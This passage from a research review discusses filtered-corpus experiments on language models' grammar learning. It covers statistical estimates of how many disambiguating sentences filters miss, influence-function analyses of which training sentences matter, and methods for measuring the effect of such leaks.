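Researchers can also check for leaks by reading a random sample of the filtered corpus. If a share q of the sentences are leaks, the chance of finding none in n sentences is (1 - q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so finding none shows only, with 95% confidence, that the share of leaks is below about 3/n. For 1,000 sentences this limit is 0.3%, which is more than the 0.22% that Yang and colleagues' filter removed. Someone who read 1,000 random sentences from the unfiltered corpus would have about an 11% chance of finding no disambiguating question. Ruling out a leak of 0.024% would take about 12,300 sentences with no leaks.

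Yang and colleagues got a much tighter limit by searching for likely leaks first. In a filtered set of 1.5 million sentences, about 11,000 had a question mark and at least two auxiliaries. They read 1,000 of these and found no leaks. By the same rule, at most 0.3% of the 11,000 are leaks, which is about 33 sentences, or 0.002% of the whole set. The limit doesn't cover leaks that the search would miss, such as questions without a question mark.

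For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", Yang and colleagues read 1,000 of 5,700 candidates and found six leaks. This implies about 34 in the whole set, with a plausible range of 13 to 74. Although their check on questions found no leaks, the question data could still contain about as many as estimated for reflexives. They consider the reflexive leak negligible and argue that it is counteracted by reflexives in the remaining text that break the usual rule, as in "building a nest in front of themselves". They don't report how many of these exceptions there are, so it is unclear how much of the leak the exceptions would offset.

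According to the paper, the filter removed any sentence with at least two nouns or pronouns before the reflexive. All six leaked sentences, including the one with "people" and "her", fit this description if names count as nouns, so the filter should have removed them. Either the parser mislabelled some words, or the code was narrower than the description.

The filter removed 0.067% of the sentences in the largest version of the corpus and missed disambiguating sentences that made up an estimated 0.002%. Its recall was about 97% if every removed sentence was disambiguating, but about 75% if only a tenth were. Yang and colleagues deliberately made their filters too broad so that they wouldn't miss anything. The filter's recall therefore can't be judged without knowing its precision, and a filter that removes a lot can still miss much of its target.

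#### The same filter with a newer parser

Dai and colleagues rebuilt Patil and colleagues' filters. For 14 of the 15 phenomena, the new filters matched a share of the corpus within 0.33 percentage points of the published figure. For passive sentences, they matched 4.30% instead of 2.67%, a difference of about 40,000 sentences. Dai and colleagues suggest that a newer version of the parser or a small change in how they marked the ends of sentences may explain the difference. Passives are easy to misparse because a word like "disliked" in "are disliked" can look like an adjective.

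If the new count is correct, the original filter left in about 38% of the sentences it should have removed. If the old count is correct, the new filter removes many sentences that are not passives with the listed verbs. Nobody has checked a sample by hand to settle this. The close match on the other phenomena is also less reassuring for rare constructions, because four of the filters match less than 0.1% of the corpus and could miss most of their targets and still be within 0.33 points.

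### Which sentences the models learn from

If a model still does well after filtering, it must have learned from something left in the corpus. Two studies from late 2026 looked for the sentences responsible using influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change without a given training sentence. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model once for every sentence, which would take far too long.

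Let f be the model's loss on a set of test pairs, which is low when the model strongly prefers the grammatical sentences. Let q be the gradient of f, the direction of weight change that raises f fastest, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training sentence i. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which corrects for the fact that some weight changes affect this loss much more than others. With N training sentences, removing sentence i changes f by about

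$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

A positive value means that removing the sentence would raise the loss. For a language model, H is too large to invert, so both studies used approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in neural networks. The rankings therefore need a separate test.

#### Removing the indirect evidence

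Dai and colleagues trained five models on the full Wikipedia corpus and ranked every training sentence by its influence on each of the 15 phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not match the filter, about 2.5% of the corpus. They removed these sentences and retrained from scratch with the same starting weights and data order. For comparison, they did the same with 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

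Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Sentences that merely shared words with the test pairs had less effect. The influential sentences often met some of the filter's grammatical conditions, typically at about five times the rate of random sentences. One was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive but no relative clause.

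Most of the influential sentences were indirect evidence, but direct evidence was much more common near the top of the ranking, as the table shows for four phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Direct evidence in the whole corpus | In the 60,000 most influential sentences | In the 100 most influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there is" or "there are" | 1.17% | 14.9% | 90.0% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 2.82% | 15.1% | 66.2% |
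| Passives | 4.30% | 12.7% | 29.4% |
| Reflexives across a relative clause | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

A sentence with direct evidence is therefore much more likely than an average sentence to be influential, so a small leak could have a disproportionate effect. For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, and accuracy fell less than when they removed the indirect group. But they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones for their influence, which biases the comparison towards a larger drop for the indirect group.

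Any direct evidence that the filters missed would count as indirect evidence in this study, and would probably rank high. Dai and colleagues expect little leakage because Patil and colleagues' filters were deliberately strict, but they did not inspect a sample, so leaks may account for an unknown part of the main 12-point result.

#### Larger corpora and larger drops

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a given phenomenon. The table shows the accuracy of both versions on three of the four phenomena they tested. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

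| Training tokens | Reflexives: full, filtered | Words like "ever": full, filtered | Quantifiers after "there are": full, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 58.1%, 61.7% | 34.0%, 18.0% | 91.7%, 68.5% |
| 130 million | 59.6%, 56.9% | 41.0%, 26.0% | 97.1%, 87.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 74.7%, 30.5% | 73.0%, 46.0% | 98.1%, 93.4% |
| 5.6 billion | 75.0%, 49.9% | 86.0%, 54.0% | 98.1%, 91.3% |

With the largest corpus, Sindlinger and colleagues' filtering lowered accuracy on reflexives and on words like "ever" to around chance. The drops in Patil and colleagues' study were much smaller, probably in part because its filters were narrower. Sindlinger and colleagues targeted reflexive agreement in general, as in "The boy hurt himself", whereas Patil and colleagues removed only particular configurations and left ordinary reflexive sentences in the corpus. A model's measured accuracy without direct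 evidence therefore depends heavily on which examples the experimenter classifies as direct evidence and removes.

The "there are" sentences are the exception, with over 90% accuracy after filtering. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples, and note that the phenomenon is easy to learn. The trend in the table fits missed examples, since a filter that misses a fixed share of sentences would miss about 80 times as many in 5.6 billion tokens as in 68 million. But the amount of indirect evidence grows in the same way, so the trend is consistent with both explanations. The study also used only one training run for each corpus.

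Sindlinger and colleagues then examined the ten most influential sentences for each test pair that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. With the largest corpus and the best of their three approximations, the target construction appeared in about 86% of these sentences for "there are", about half for words like "ever", and 30% for reflexives. Most of the other sentences were still related to the target. For "The boy hurt himself", a related sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee".

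Above-chance accuracy after filtering may not mean that a model has learned a grammatical rule. Yang and colleagues also tested a statistical model that predicts each word from the four words before it. On question formation, with the direct evidence removed, it scored between 57% and 61%, while their transformers scored between 54% and 56%. With only four words of context, the statistical model cannot relate an auxiliary to a verb on the far side of a long clause. It must have used local word sequences that happen to differ between the two sentences of a pair, and the transformers could have done the same.

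### Measuring the effect of a leak

Nobody can show that a large natural corpus is free of disambiguating sentences, so it is more useful to test whether the remaining ones change the result, for example by adding known amounts of them. Suppose f(r) is a model's score when disambiguating sentences make up a share r of its training data. If a share ℓ was left in by accident and the experimenter adds a share x, the measured score is f(x + ℓ). If the score hardly changes as x rises from 0 to 0.1%, an accidental share well below 0.1% probably has little effect.

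Yang and colleagues' experiment can be read this way. They trained models on the filtered corpus and on a version of the same length with direct evidence put back at its natural rate. The table shows the average accuracy of three transformers in each condition.

| Words of training text | Questions: filtered, evidence put back | Reflexives: filtered, evidence put back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7%, 55.0% | 52.8%, 53.4% |
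| 30 million | 54.7%, 53.3% | 57.6%, 57.3% |
| 50 million | 53.8%, 54.1% | 65.1%, 62.1% |

Putting all of the direct evidence back did not consistently help. The estimated reflexive leak is about a thirtieth of that amount, so it is unlikely to explain the models' scores. The result for questions is less informative, because the models barely beat chance in either condition and may not have been able to use the evidence.

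The method fails when the leak is already large enough to teach the rule. Adding more examples then makes no difference, and the curve is flat at a high score instead of a low one. The "there are" sentences could be such a case, since the filtered models were already close to the full ones. The experimenter would instead have to make the filter stricter in steps and see whether accuracy falls. But stricter filters also remove more harmless sentences, so a fall might have other causes. Removing a random group of sentences, matched in number and length, for comparison would help rule these out.

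Another weakness is that leaked sentences are not a random sample of disambiguating ones. A filter tends to miss long, unusual or badly transcribed sentences, and a model may learn less from these than from the clear examples an experimenter adds. If so, the curve overstates the effect of the leak.

An easier check is to train a model with no added examples and see whether it adopts the linguistic rule. Kuribayashi and Baldwin did this for their natural captions. The models did not come to prefer the hierarchical rule, and the researchers concluded that parser errors had not biased them towards it.

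This check can detect only leaks big enough to change the model's preference on their own. Those models began to change only at an injection rate of about 0.5%, so a few hundred leaked captions (about 0.1%) could have gone unnoticed in the run without injection. In the other runs, they would still have added to the injected captions, so a true threshold of 0.5%, for example, would have looked like 0.4%. The check also applies only to the model and training length the researchers used, since a pretrained model might respond to a leak too small to affect a new one.

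If the model adopts the linguistic rule without any added examples, the check cannot show whether the cause is a leak, indirect evidence or the model's own bias.

Invented words avoid the problem of finding every leak, because they occur only where the experimenter puts them. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Oba and colleagues (2024), who added sentences with made-up words to the training text. Some gave direct evidence about the new word, as in "[new word] loves herself". Others gave only indirect evidence, as in "[new word] helping the child loves herself". The models learned from the direct examples but failed to generalise from the indirect ones. This is a reason to doubt that success after filtering always comes from indirect evidence, but the experiment is narrower than filtered corpus training. It tests whether a model can work out how one new word behaves when the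 rest of the corpus still contains all the usual evidence about reflexives.
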